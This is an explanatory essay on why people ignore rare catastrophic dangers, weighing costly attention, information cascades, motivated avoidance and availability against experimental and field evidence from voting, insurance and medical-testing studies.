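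She could also rely on experts. This is reasonable if they have studied the danger itself, if at least some of them reached their views independently, and if they would speak up about a problem. Experts in a neighbouring subject may not have studied it. For example, nearly two-thirds of the AI experts in Field's survey had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. To choose between experts who disagree, Ruth may also need some of the knowledge she hoped to do without.

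### Refusing to follow a clever argument

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a stricter rule in his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He refuses to change his mind about subjects like ancient history, however good an argument sounds, and he thinks most people should do the same on most subjects. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other crackpots, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what archaeology professors believe.

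His reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks 1% of the strange claims she hears are true and 90% of the true ones come with an argument that convinces her.

| False claims that also convince her | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 3% | 23% |

Ruth should keep her original estimate of 1% if false claims convince her as often as true ones, because being convinced is then no evidence that a claim is true. If she is good at spotting bad arguments, she should take a convincing one much more seriously. Alexander trusts his own judgement in most fields. Ruth could test hers as he did, by reading the best arguments for several claims that can't all be true and seeing how many convince her.

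Alexander goes further than this reasoning allows when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right. An uninformative argument leaves Ruth's estimate at 1%, not zero, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe may justify acting on it. But if she acts on every small chance of an enormous loss, anyone can manipulate her by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this Pascal's Mugging. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against it, or met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

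Ignoring arguments one can't check is therefore most reasonable when somebody else is checking them. Alexander gives the example of doctors, who ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for institutions to review the evidence and tell them what to conclude. If no institution does this for a new danger, or if its conclusions never reach Ruth, she still won't know whether the danger is real after refusing to listen. Alexander concedes that only people without this kind of caution can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

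### Waiting for others to act

Ruth might save even more effort by reasoning that other people would be acting if the danger were serious. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's emergency model, people prepare less when others are unprepared because they benefit from doing what others do. Ruth instead treats other people's behaviour as evidence about the danger, and gains nothing by copying it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many people have examined the danger. Suppose Ruth thinks it has a 10% chance of being real, and that anyone who examines a real danger has a 30% chance of raising the alarm. If ten people have examined it independently and none has raised the alarm, she can lower her estimate to about 0.3%. If nobody has examined it, her estimate should stay at 10%, even if millions of people are carrying on as usual. The more people follow the rule instead of examining the danger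 themselves, the less Ruth can learn by following it.

The rule can fail even when everyone examines the danger. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and people examine it one after another. Each person forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people did but not their impressions. She acts if she thinks the danger is probably real, ignores it if she thinks it probably isn't, and tosses a coin if she thinks both are equally likely.

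If the danger is real, the first person has a 30% chance of getting the wrong impression and ignoring it. The second then ignores it too if he gets the same impression, and half the time if he doesn't, because his impression and the first person's behaviour are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Both therefore ignore it about 20% of the time. When that happens, the third person ignores it whatever her own impression, because the behaviour of the first two outweighs it. The fourth learns nothing from her choice, so he ignores the danger for the same reason she did, as does everyone after him.

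Economists call this an information cascade. It can also start later, if the first two people disagree. In all, there is about a 25% chance that a large population ends up ignoring a real danger, although a majority vote among a hundred people who each relied on their own impression would almost never be wrong. The result is the same without the even odds, for example if a danger has a 1% chance of being real and people act whenever they think the chance is above 1%.

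Ruth comes along after a thousand people have ignored the danger, but only the first two based their choices on their own impressions. If the odds were even at the start, she should still think there is about a 25% chance that the danger is real, the same as if she had seen only those two. She may instead feel almost certain that it isn't real because so many people have ignored it.

Because so little evidence supports the cascade, a little new evidence can break it. A public warning from a source that is right 80% of the time would raise the estimate to about 57%, and the next person would again rely on her own impression. People could also prevent the cascade by telling each other what they found as well as showing what they did. But somebody has to examine the danger first, and each person has a reason to free ride on that effort.

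## Do people learn more when knowledge pays more?

If people ignore a danger because learning about it isn't worth the effort, they should learn more when they have more to gain or lose, when their own choice has more effect on the result, and when learning takes less effort. Downs and Sims explain ignorance in different ways, but both theories imply this pattern, with some exceptions. For example, if Ruth would buy protection whatever a forecast said, making the protection more effective wouldn't make the forecast more useful to her. A person who has never heard of the danger can't respond to any of these changes. Researchers have looked for these effects in laboratories, at elections and after floods.

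### Counting red balls for money

The simplest test gives people all the information and varies only the reward for looking at it carefully. In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) showed participants a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asked how many were red. In an easier version, 41 people chose between 47 and 53, which were equally likely. In a harder version, 46 others chose between 49 and 51. The prize for a right answer was $2, $10, $20 or $30, and each person faced each prize fifty times.

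People gave more right answers when the prize was larger, as both theories imply. Sims's theory with Shannon's measure of information also implies how much more. For a prize of x, Matějka and McKay's choice rule reduces to

$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/\lambda}}$$

Under Shannon's formula, a single cost of attention λ should fit all four prizes, but the λ that fitted people's answers rose with the prize. Participants were more careful over small prizes, and less careful over large ones, than the formula implies. With the best single λ for the easier version, accuracy should rise from 56% at $2 to 97% at $30. Caplin and Dean also tried a more flexible formula, which fitted the real answers much better and puts accuracy at about 77% for $2 and 85% for $30.

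The two formulas differ most when the stakes are high. Once mistakes in the easier version are rare, halving them takes another $6 in prize money under Shannon's formula, but a prize about 64 times as large under the flexible one. Neither figure is reliable far above $30, but they show how much the predictions depend on the choice of formula. The earlier calculations of when Ruth would start to notice a rare disaster used Shannon's formula, so there is little reason to trust their exact numbers.

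One objection is that $30 may not feel fifteen times as good as $2. Caplin and Dean therefore estimated each person's attitude to risk from a series of choices between lotteries. They could do this reliably for 50 people, of whom 17 responded significantly less than Shannon's formula implies before adjusting for risk attitude, and 13 after. Two responded significantly more. Most people's responses did not differ significantly from the formula, although fifty answers per prize are too few to detect a modest difference.

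The rewards were also smaller than they looked, because the experimenters paid for only one question in 200, chosen at random. On average, the $2 prize was worth a cent and the $30 prize 15 cents. People who were right about three-quarters of the time when a correct answer was worth a cent probably had other motives, such as pride, or had nothing better to do in the laboratory. Ruth, by contrast, could spend her free evening on many things other than the article in front of her.

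Later work supports this. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test that doesn't assume a particular cost formula. In simple cases, people adjusted their attention to the rewards as the theory requires. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that attention follows incentives, but not in the way Shannon's formula predicts. Their best model allows some possibilities to be harder to tell apart than others. Under Shannon's formula, telling 49 red balls from 51 takes no more attention than telling 10 from 90, as long as the two numbers in each pair are equally likely. A danger whose early signs look almost normal may therefore be easier to miss than the formula suggests.

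### Does having to vote make people study?

Voting in Brazil is voluntary at 16 and 17 but compulsory from 18. People who turn 18 just before an election must vote, but they should otherwise be much like those who turn 18 just after it. De Leon and Rizzi (2013) used this cutoff in *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis* to find out whether people study politics because they are going to vote.

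In the four days after the first round of Brazil's 2010 presidential election, researchers surveyed 5,562 students in 109 classrooms in São Paulo, concentrating on the 3,236 who were within fifteen months of their eighteenth birthday. Turnout jumped by 15 to 27 percentage points at 18, when voting becomes compulsory, depending on the method of estimation. Students under 18 answered about half the questions on a political quiz correctly, and in the main estimate voting changed this by a fifth of a percentage point. Nor did voting clearly change how often students followed politics in newspapers, on television news or online. In one of the estimates, students who had to vote watched one or two more campaign broadcasts, but these ran in prime time on free channels, so viewers didn't have to look for them.

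Downs's theory predicts this result, since making Ruth vote doesn't make her vote more likely to decide the election. The result counts against the political scientist Arend Lijphart's argument that compulsory voting serves as civic education, and against theories in which people study because they would blame themselves for voting wrongly. But it doesn't show that students had weighed the effort of studying against its tiny expected benefit. A student who had never thought about the odds, or who believed she already knew enough, would have behaved the same way.

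The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Students who voted scored 7 points higher than those who didn't, so the study can't rule out that voting accounts for the whole gap. *The Consequences of Being Forced to Vote* (2012), an earlier paper by de Leon and Rizzi, reported the opposite, that the obligation makes citizens considerably more informed. It used the same cutoff and apparently the same survey, which suggests that the answer depends on how one analyses the data. In *Compulsory Voting and TV News Consumption*, Bruce and Costa Lima (2015) compared young Brazilians in a national survey and found that those who had to vote watched more television news. But watching the news takes little effort and doesn't necessarily improve anyone's vote.

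A cutoff like this works only if people know the rule. Turgeon and Blais (2021), in *Am I obliged to vote?*, documented confusion about it in a sample of 8,008 Brazilians. This is probably a minor problem for the São Paulo study, since about 95% of the students near the cutoff knew whether they had to vote. A bigger problem is that the obligation was weak. The fine for missing one election was at most about $2, and a student who votes only to avoid it has little reason to spend an evening comparing the candidates.

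### Buying information in laboratory elections

In a laboratory, researchers can use small groups to give a voter a 1 in 3 chance of deciding the result, compared with 1 in 10 million in a national election. In *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2016), Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim had 368 students vote in groups of 3, 7 or 13. A computer gave each group either a red jar or a blue one. Members could pay to draw a ball, which in most sessions matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. Everyone then had to vote on the jar's colour, and if the majority was right, each member earned a dollar.

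Buying a ball makes a member's vote 20 percentage points more likely to be right, but this affects the result only if the other members split evenly. In a group of three, if the other two members both buy, they split evenly 42% of the time, so a ball is worth 8.4 cents. In a group of seven, if the other members buy nothing, they split evenly 31% of the time, so a ball is worth about 6.3 cents. At a price of 8 cents, selfish members should therefore always buy in groups of three and never in larger groups.

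Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2014), in *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, ran a similar experiment with about 270 students in Mexico City. Each member could buy a ball that indicated the correct choice two-thirds of the time, at a random price between 0.1% and 10% of the prize. Members could also abstain from voting. Under majority rule, selfish members should have bought whenever the price was below 5.6% of the prize in groups of three, and below 3.9% in groups of seven.

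| Experiment | Group size | Predicted share who buy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, ball right 70% of the time, price 8 cents | 3 | 100% | 58% |
| | 7 | 0% | 51% |
| | 13 | 0% | 46% |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, ball always right, price 8 cents | 3 | 83% | 82% |
| | 7 | 45% | 56% |
| Elbittar and colleagues, majority rule | 3 | 56% | 33% |
| | 7 | 39% | 33% |

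People clearly bought less in larger groups only when the ball was always right, and the drop was smaller than the theory predicts. With the less reliable ball, the fall from 58% to 46% could be due to chance. In Mexico City, buying didn't fall.

The prediction for the 70% ball is a harsh test because a difference of about two cents separates everyone buying from nobody buying. A member who slightly misjudged the odds, or was curious about the ball, would depart from it. A fairer test is to compare people's purchases with what the ball was worth given how often the others actually bought. On that basis, it was worth 9.5 cents in groups of three, 5.5 in groups of seven and 3.7 in groups of thirteen. From the smallest groups to the largest, its value fell by three-fifths, but the share who bought it fell by only a fifth. Nearly half the members of the largest groups still paid 8 cents for it.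 Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to random mistakes combined with a dislike of risk.

Price had a stronger effect than group size. In groups of three with the less reliable ball, 70% bought at 5 cents, 58% at 8 cents and 27% at 25 cents. Raising the price from 8 cents to 25 made the ball about three times as expensive relative to its value, and only 27% bought it. Moving from groups of three to groups of thirteen made it about 2.6 times as expensive by the same measure, but 46% still bought it. One likely reason is that people knew the price but had to work out their chance of deciding the vote. If real voters know as little about that chance as Friedman believes, they may respond to the effort of learning and hardly at all to how much their vote matters. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only four sessions for each combination of price and group size.

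Some people buy information for the sake of the group. In *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, Mechtenberg and Tyran (2018) put 168 students in Vienna into groups of seven that chose between two building contractors. Each member earned €25 if the group chose the better one, though only one round in 24 counted for payment. A member could buy a tip that was right 60% of the time. When the experimenters imposed the vote, 76% bought the tip at €0.10, 65% at €0.90 and 55% at €1.70. Buying again fell as the price rose, but much less than if members had been selfish and coordinated as well as possible, in which case the shares would have been 100%, 43% and 14%.

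Concern for the other members could account for much of the extra buying. At €1.70, selfish members would leave the purchase to one person, but the group earns most if all seven buy. Other groups voted only if enough members had signed a petition asking for a vote. Their members bought more at every price, and 71% bought even at €1.70. Mechtenberg and Tyran think the petition made members expect others to buy, which made them want to do their share. The same expectation would have given a selfish member no more reason to buy. It is hard to say how far this goodwill would extend from a group of seven to a country of 300 million.

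The students in Mexico City, by contrast, bought too little information. More than 60% of those who bought nothing still voted, although an uninformed vote can cancel an informed one and abstaining was free. Elbittar and colleagues explain both facts by supposing that about 40% of the students trusted hunches about the jar. Friedman likewise describes voters who learn nothing because they think they already know enough, but in this experiment the hunches were certainly worthless. Some students may also have voted because they were bored. In Vienna, where members who abstained got a quiz question instead, only about 10% voted without information.

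Laboratory elections also help explain the Brazilian result. Großer and Seebauer (2016), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, found that people bought information more often when they had to vote than when they could abstain. Their groups had three or seven members, so a compulsory vote had a good chance of affecting the outcome, unlike a vote for president of Brazil. The larger groups collected more information on average, but a group of seven can do that even if each member buys less often. According to Meyer and Rentschler's *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, compulsory voting produces more informed voters only if information is cheap compared with voting, because people vote without information when it is expensive.

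### Why do people insure after the flood?

Ruth's vote may have almost no effect, but an insurance policy pays her if her own house floods. Low efficacy therefore doesn't explain why many people go without insurance, but the effort of learning about the risk might. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that people fail to insure against rare, large losses, even at favourable prices, because finding out the true probability takes effort that they don't make when they expect the risk to be small.

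Suppose a flood would cost Ruth $100,000, and insurance costs $500 a year. She thinks there is a 90% chance that her yearly flood risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 50. Her expected loss is $290 a year, so she doesn't insure. If she learned that the risk was 1 in 50, she would buy the policy and gain $1,500 on average in the first year. She has a 10% chance of learning this, so finding out is worth $150 to her for that year. If finding out would take $200 worth of her time, she stays uninsured, even if her risk is in fact 1 in 50.

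The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an insurer or regulator could help by doing the search for Ruth and telling her the answer. But Kunreuther and Pauly present a model and don't measure how much time people would need. The result also depends on Ruth's first guess. If she had guessed 20% instead of 10%, finding out would have been worth $300, and she would have done it.

A flood in the next town could raise her guess in this way. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared records of large floods with the number of flood insurance policies across the United States. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood and then declined, reaching its old level after roughly nine years. In unflooded places that shared a television market with flooded ones, the rise was about a third as large.

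The effort of paying attention can account for the rise, since a flood brings people news of the danger that they would otherwise have had to look for. The later fall is harder to explain. If Ruth makes the effort to learn that her risk is 1 in 50, she should keep her policy for as long as that remains true. Nine years without a flood don't justify the fall either. Suppose a town has two floods in fifty years, then a third. Nine years later its record is three floods in sixty years, or 5% a year, compared with 3.3% if the third had never happened. Someone who remembered the whole record would still be more worried than before the third flood. Gallagher concludes that people learn from floods but forget them, or never hear about the earlier ones. New residents, for example, may not know about a flood that happened before they moved in.

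Psychologists would point to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Availability fits the effect of television well, because people easily recall pictures of a flood in another town. Forgetting and availability both imply that worry fades with time, so insurance sales provide little evidence for one over the other. Forgetting explains the fall in sales better than the effort of attention does, although both can contribute if people find it too much trouble to look up what they have forgotten.

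The response was also small. If 10 households in 100 had insurance before the flood, a 9% rise means that about 11 had it afterwards. Most uninsured households stayed uninsured even after a flood had shown them the danger without any effort on their part, so the effort of learning about the risk can't fully explain why they had no insurance. Some may have judged correctly that insurance wasn't worth the price, and others may have been unable to afford it.

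Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. This gives governments a reason to spend too little on preparedness.

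The idea that people ignore risks because learning about them takes effort fits voting on disaster spending better than it fits insurance. A family knows when it receives a relief payment. To reward a president for a stronger flood wall, voters would have to know that the government had built it and estimate how much damage it had prevented, and the voter in Downs's theory has no reason to take that trouble. Voters may also forget who built the wall, since it may not hold back a flood until years after the president has left office. The availability heuristic would also favour relief, which arrives when people are talking about the disaster. County results can't separate these causes because they don't measure what voters knew. A better test would be to tell some voters about the preparedness spending and see whether they rewarded it. Presidents may also send relief to places where they expect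 it to win votes, which would make the effect of relief harder to measure.

### How strong is the response?

Most of this evidence points in the predicted direction. People look harder when the prize is larger and buy less information when its price rises, and some insure after a flood has brought the danger to their attention. The evidence is weakest for efficacy, the effect of a person's chance of deciding the outcome. Only one of the laboratory comparisons showed a clear drop in information buying when that chance was lower, and the Brazilian study couldn't test the effect because compulsory voting left the chance almost unchanged.

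People usually responded to incentives much less than the theories imply. Making the prize fifteen times as large cut mistakes in the easier ball-counting task from about 23% to 15%. In Vienna, a tip seventeen times as expensive still attracted more than half of the students. With responses this weak, people learn more than they should when knowledge is nearly useless to them, and less than they should when it is very valuable. Having little influence over a catastrophe is therefore unlikely, on its own, to stop everyone from learning about it, and enormous stakes alone are unlikely to make most people study it.

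Even a weak response can have a large effect when the incentives differ enormously, as they do between a laboratory and a national election. With the less reliable ball, a vote had about a 47% chance of mattering in groups of three and an 18% chance in groups of thirteen. If the share of people buying the ball kept falling at the rate it fell between those groups, only about 1% would still pay 8 cents for it when the chance was 1 in 10 million. If the prize were also $100,000 instead of a dollar, and people responded to that just as weakly, nearly a quarter would. Such a long extrapolation is guesswork. But the students responded most to price, and Ruth's article takes her an hour, which is worth $25 to her. If the share who bought kept falling as it did between 8 and 25 cents, only about 1 in 80 would pay $25, even in a group of three.

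## How can costly attention be told apart from not wanting to know?

People in the laboratory bought less information when its price rose, which suggests that Ruth skips the article because it would take her an hour, though fear may also be part of her reason. Suppose the article is worth 2 units to her as a guide to action, and reading it would take 1.5 units of effort and cause 1 unit of worry. She skips it because the effort and worry together outweigh the benefit. She would listen if a friend offered to sum it up in a minute, and she would read the whole thing if someone convinced her that it wasn't frightening. An experimenter who tried only the summary would put her choice down to lack of time and miss the fear, and one who tried only the reassurance would make the opposite mistake.

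This Ruth does not meet Golman and colleagues' criteria for actively avoiding the article. She knows it exists, but she would accept its contents if learning them took no time or effort. Only someone whose dread outweighs everything useful in the article would refuse even then, so the criteria miss people who skip it because of fear and effort together, when neither alone would have stopped them.

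To meet the first condition, a person only has to know that the information exists. A teacher can avoid her students' ratings without knowing whether they are good or bad. Ruth learns about that much from a headline. Someone who has never heard of the danger can't be avoiding information about it, so an experimenter has to tell that person the information exists before testing anything else. If the person then reads it eagerly, the earlier ignorance was radical.

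Reading the article doesn't prove that Ruth has accepted what it says, either. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eil and Rao in which people received hints about how their intelligence or looks compared with others'. People raised their opinion of themselves after good news more than they lowered it after bad news. A test that records only whether people looked would not detect this difference.

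### Why doing nothing proves little

Both explanations predict that Ruth will ignore a danger she can't affect. On the economic view, information she can't use isn't worth an hour of her time. On theories in which people suppress a fear they can't relieve, she avoids the subject because thinking about it would upset her without making her any safer. Both also predict that she would be more likely to read the article if she had something effective to do about the danger, because the article would then be more useful and less distressing.

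In one experiment that Golman and colleagues report, between 33% and 47% of people were willing to take a genetic test for a condition with no treatment, compared with 80% to 93% when a treatment existed. This difference could arise without fear, because a diagnosis is more useful when the condition can be treated. Golman and colleagues also cite a survey in which 39% of people said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer, and people who thought little could prevent cancer were more likely to give this answer. That seems more like aversion than indifference, but what people say in a survey may differ from what they would do.

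Another study they cite found that people who expected bad news to devastate them were less keen to hear it, except when they believed they could reduce the risk. Fear may therefore keep people from information mainly when they feel unable to reduce the risk. If so, there may be no single answer to how much neglect comes from fear and how much from low efficacy.

### What each explanation predicts

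Other changes separate the explanations better. The table also includes a third group of explanations, in which people neglect a danger because it doesn't feel real or because they are unmoved by large numbers.

| What the experimenter changes | Costly attention or low efficacy | Not wanting to know | Danger doesn't feel real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the information free and effortless | Looks if it might be useful | Still declines | Looks, but reacts little |
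| Shows it unless she opts out | Leaves it on | Opts out | Leaves it on |
| Pays her to look | Looks once the pay covers her time | Wants more than for a dull article of the same length | Looks once the pay covers her time |
| Offers a little money not to look at free information | Refuses if it is useful, accepts if not | Accepts | Probably accepts |
| Charges her for not looking | Doesn't pay | May pay | Doesn't pay |
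| Gives her something effective to do | Looks more | Looks more | Changes little |
| Makes the possible news worse but no more useful | Changes little | Looks less | Changes little unless the news is more vivid |
| Adds a vivid picture but no new facts | Changes little | Looks less | Takes more interest |

The amount people want to be paid to read about a risk helps answer this question only when compared with what they would accept to read about something else. If Ruth would read an hour-long article about tax law for $25 but wants $60 to read an equally long one about extinction, her time can't account for the extra $35.

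Charging people to avoid information is a better test for not wanting to know than paying them to avoid it. Suppose the article's main finding is on Ruth's screen, hidden under a strip that she can remove with no effort. She will take a dollar to leave the strip in place if she dreads the finding, but also if she is sure it's useless to her. She wouldn't pay a dollar to leave the strip there just because the finding was useless. Paying would suggest that she dreads it, unless she has a strategic reason for ignorance, such as wanting to be able to say truthfully that she didn't know.

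Worse news tends to be more useful. If a danger is deadlier, protection against it is usually worth more, so Ruth has more reason to find out about it. So when people look less as the news gets worse, costly attention is unlikely to be the explanation.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered students blood tests for herpes type 1, which causes cold sores, and type 2, which affects the genitals. WGBH's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014) describes how they tried to remove every reason for refusing except not wanting to know. All the students had to give blood, and anyone who refused testing had to pour the sample down the sink. The results were confidential, and students gave up $10 if they refused a test.

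Even so, 5% refused the type 1 test and 16% refused the type 2 test. The most common reason they gave was that the result might cause them needless stress or anxiety. Everyone who refused the type 1 test also refused the type 2 test. About two-thirds of those who refused the type 2 test were therefore willing to take the type 1 test, so they evidently didn't object to testing itself.

Costly attention can't explain why anyone would give up $10 to know less. Fear can, but a student may also have a practical reason not to find out, since knowing she has genital herpes may make her feel obliged to tell her partners. The experiment compared only two groups of 97 people, so 5% of the total is about ten people. Most students took both tests. But having to give up $10 to refuse probably led some students with a milder preference for not knowing to take them, so 16% may underestimate how many would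 rather not have known.

Investors behave similarly in daily life. Golman and colleagues report that people check their retirement accounts more often when the market has risen than when it has fallen, although logging in takes the same effort. The difference is even stronger for second and later logins on a weekend, when the market is closed and there is nothing new to see. It is also stronger among investors with large holdings, whereas rational inattention predicts that people will be more attentive when they have more at stake. Not looking might still be sensible for someone who knows she would panic and sell.

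Huntington disease is a harder case, because the news concerns an early death. This inherited brain disease usually begins in middle age, has no cure, and kills people about twenty years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and a blood test can show with certainty whether they do. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study that followed 1,001 people at risk for up to ten years, during which fewer than 10% took the test.

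The low testing rate alone proves little, because people are slow to do many things that would benefit them, such as arranging their retirement savings well, as Oster and her co-authors point out. The participants' beliefs are better evidence. Doctors in the study examined them regularly but didn't tell them their conclusions. Untested people with signs that made the doctors at least 99% sure of the disease put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying it.

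People also acted on their hopes. After adjustment for age and similar differences, those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't carry it, even when their symptoms implied a 90% chance of disease. Someone who skips a test only because it's too much trouble should still plan for the risk she knows she faces.

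Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which an untested person can choose what to believe. Believing that she is healthy makes her happier in the years before the disease, but it also leads her to plan badly. If she takes the test and it finds the gene, she loses that pleasant belief, which may be worse for her than planning badly. As her symptoms get worse, planning badly does her more harm, so she becomes more likely to take the test. People in the study did test more as their risk rose, many of them to confirm what their symptoms already showed. This is odd behaviour for someone who wants only useful information, because by then she would learn little from the test.

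This rise in testing means that greater danger doesn't always make frightened people look away. The herpes experiment made the possible news worse, while worsening Huntington symptoms make bad news more likely. The evidence on likelihood is mixed, since Golman and colleagues cite research in which women with worsening breast cancer symptoms waited longer to see a doctor. A study that changes how bad the news would be is therefore easier to interpret than one that changes how likely bad news is.

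Brain damage could explain some of the false optimism. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) explains that the disease harms parts of the brain needed to notice one's own symptoms. Patients underrate their own difficulties but judge other people's abilities accurately, and in one study half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. In Oster's data, the people with the clearest signs were the most likely to report no risk at all. This pattern fits brain damage better than it fits the chosen-belief model.

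Klinowski and Paulsen accept that the model may be right for people without the gene. At least half of those at risk don't carry it, and since fewer than 10% of all those at risk have been tested, at least four-fifths of the non-carriers must have gone untested. So the damage can't explain most of the reluctance to test, but it does make the most striking beliefs weaker evidence of a motive. The beliefs of people facing other dangers may be much less distorted.

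### A button that many people don't press

Guilt is another reason for not wanting to know. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave people a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. The game had two equally likely versions. In the first, taking $6 gave a stranger $1, and taking $5 gave the stranger $5. The second swapped the stranger's payments, so taking $6 was best for both. Players could click a button to find out which version they were playing.

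Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% of the players chose without clicking the button. In 14 later articles on the same game, 45% of people (1,492 of 3,332) did the same, with rates ranging from 16% to 73%. The button was visible and free, so players who didn't click it seem to meet the criteria for active avoidance. Many researchers conclude that these players want to take the $6 without thinking of themselves as selfish.

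Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. They found that 40% avoided the information, and that generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common when players could choose whether to learn the consequences than when experimenters told them. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, reports a fall from 55% to 39%.

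Innocent inattention could have produced an even larger fall than this one, so the fall is limited evidence that players didn't want to know. A player who hasn't clicked has no reason to take $5, even if she is kind, because the stranger gets $3 on average either way. If 40% of players had overlooked the button and then all taken $6, generous choices would have fallen to 60% of 55%, or 33%.

The researchers also compared players who asked for the information with players who received it without asking. Those who asked were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous. If only distraction or confusion had kept some players from clicking, the two groups should have been equally generous, so Vu and colleagues conclude that some people stayed ignorant to have an excuse. But rational ignorance predicts the same gap even if nobody wanted an excuse. A player who will take the $6 regardless has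 no use for the information and may not think it worth a click, while a generous player needs it to know what to do.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, designed a better comparison. Across six studies with 6,421 people, they ran the usual game alongside a version in which the player's own payment went to a second stranger, so the player had nothing to gain by being selfish and needed no excuse. Between 62% and 73% of players avoided the information in the usual game, and between 41% and 56% did so in the new version. By this measure, concern for self-image accounted for only 14% to 34% of the avoidance.

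Players may have been less attentive because none of the money was theirs, so Exley and Kessler tested a third version in which the player received both payments. On average, she would earn $1.05 if she clicked and chose the better option, and 90 cents if she made the best possible guess without clicking. Yet 55% didn't click, almost the same as the 56% in that study's version with two strangers. So many people probably gave up 15 cents because they hurried, misunderstood the instructions or didn't bother, rather than because they were afraid of the answer.

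A free button is therefore a weak test of avoidance, because people have to notice the button and understand what it's for before they click it. Changing the default makes the test better. When Exley and Kessler made people decide whether to see the information before they could do anything else, avoidance in the usual game fell from 65% to 21%. In another study, where the payments gave nobody a reason to want an excuse, the same change reduced avoidance from 45% to 20% among people choosing for two strangers.

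Grossman and Hua interpret the effect of defaults differently. They argue that ignorance is a better excuse when a person has failed to click than when she has refused to know, and they cite experiments in which people easily overcame a default of ignorance once it no longer served as an excuse. Both interpretations may be partly right. Avoidance fell by 44 points where people could use an excuse and by 25 where they couldn't, so perhaps a little over half of the larger fall was unrelated to excuses. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies with different payments.

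These results show that an experimenter needs a comparison group with no motive to avoid the information. Without one, most of the ignorance that Exley and Kessler found to be unrelated to self-image would have looked wilful. The results don't show how much of the neglect of a catastrophe comes from fear. The game threatens a player's good opinion of herself over a few dollars or cents, and the figure of a fifth could be very different if the threat were to her life.

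### Dangers that don't feel real

Ruth might read a free summary, understand it and still do nothing, although she is neither busy nor afraid. One possible reason is availability, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This habit may also help explain why people buy insurance after a flood. It leads most people to guess that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter, although the reverse is true, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Avoidance doesn't explain this mistake, since the question gives people nothing to fear.

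The same habit could make people ignore dangers that nobody has lived through. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the writer Bryan Walsh, who argues that people treat such threats "as unreal" because they have never seen an asteroid heading for the Earth. People have strong geological evidence that asteroids can cause extinctions, but no experience of it. Another explanation is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. If a danger to a billion people feels only slightly worse than a danger to a thousand, Ruth may give both about the same attention.

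The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combines such explanations in what he calls the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a public lecture by Wiener from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), societies can overcome the ordinary tragedy by learning from experience to act together, but rare global catastrophes offer hardly any experience to learn from. Wiener attributes the neglect of these catastrophes to the absence of vivid examples, numbness in the face of mass death, and weak deterrence of those who create the danger.

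Weak deterrence belongs with the economic explanations, since it works the same way as limited liability. The other two are mistakes in judgement. Wiener also observes that experts tend to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. All the explanations can account for that, since experts find the subject easier to study, have chosen to think about it and know more examples.

A better test would change how vivid a danger is without telling people anything new. A film about a fictional flood would do this, whereas a real flood would also show people that floods happen. If people take more interest in their own flood risk after watching the film, costly attention can't easily explain it, unless the film merely reminded them of a question they had been meaning to look up. An experimenter could check for that by giving another group a plain reminder.

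Numbness to the number of deaths needs a different test. Suppose one group reads about a danger that would kill 10,000 people and another reads about one that would kill a billion, with the same small risk to each reader. If both groups are equally concerned, they may be numb to the difference, or they may care only about themselves. Showing both numbers to the same people would help to tell which. Someone who then wants to spend far more on the larger danger does care about strangers, but the size of the number hadn't affected her concern when she saw it alone.

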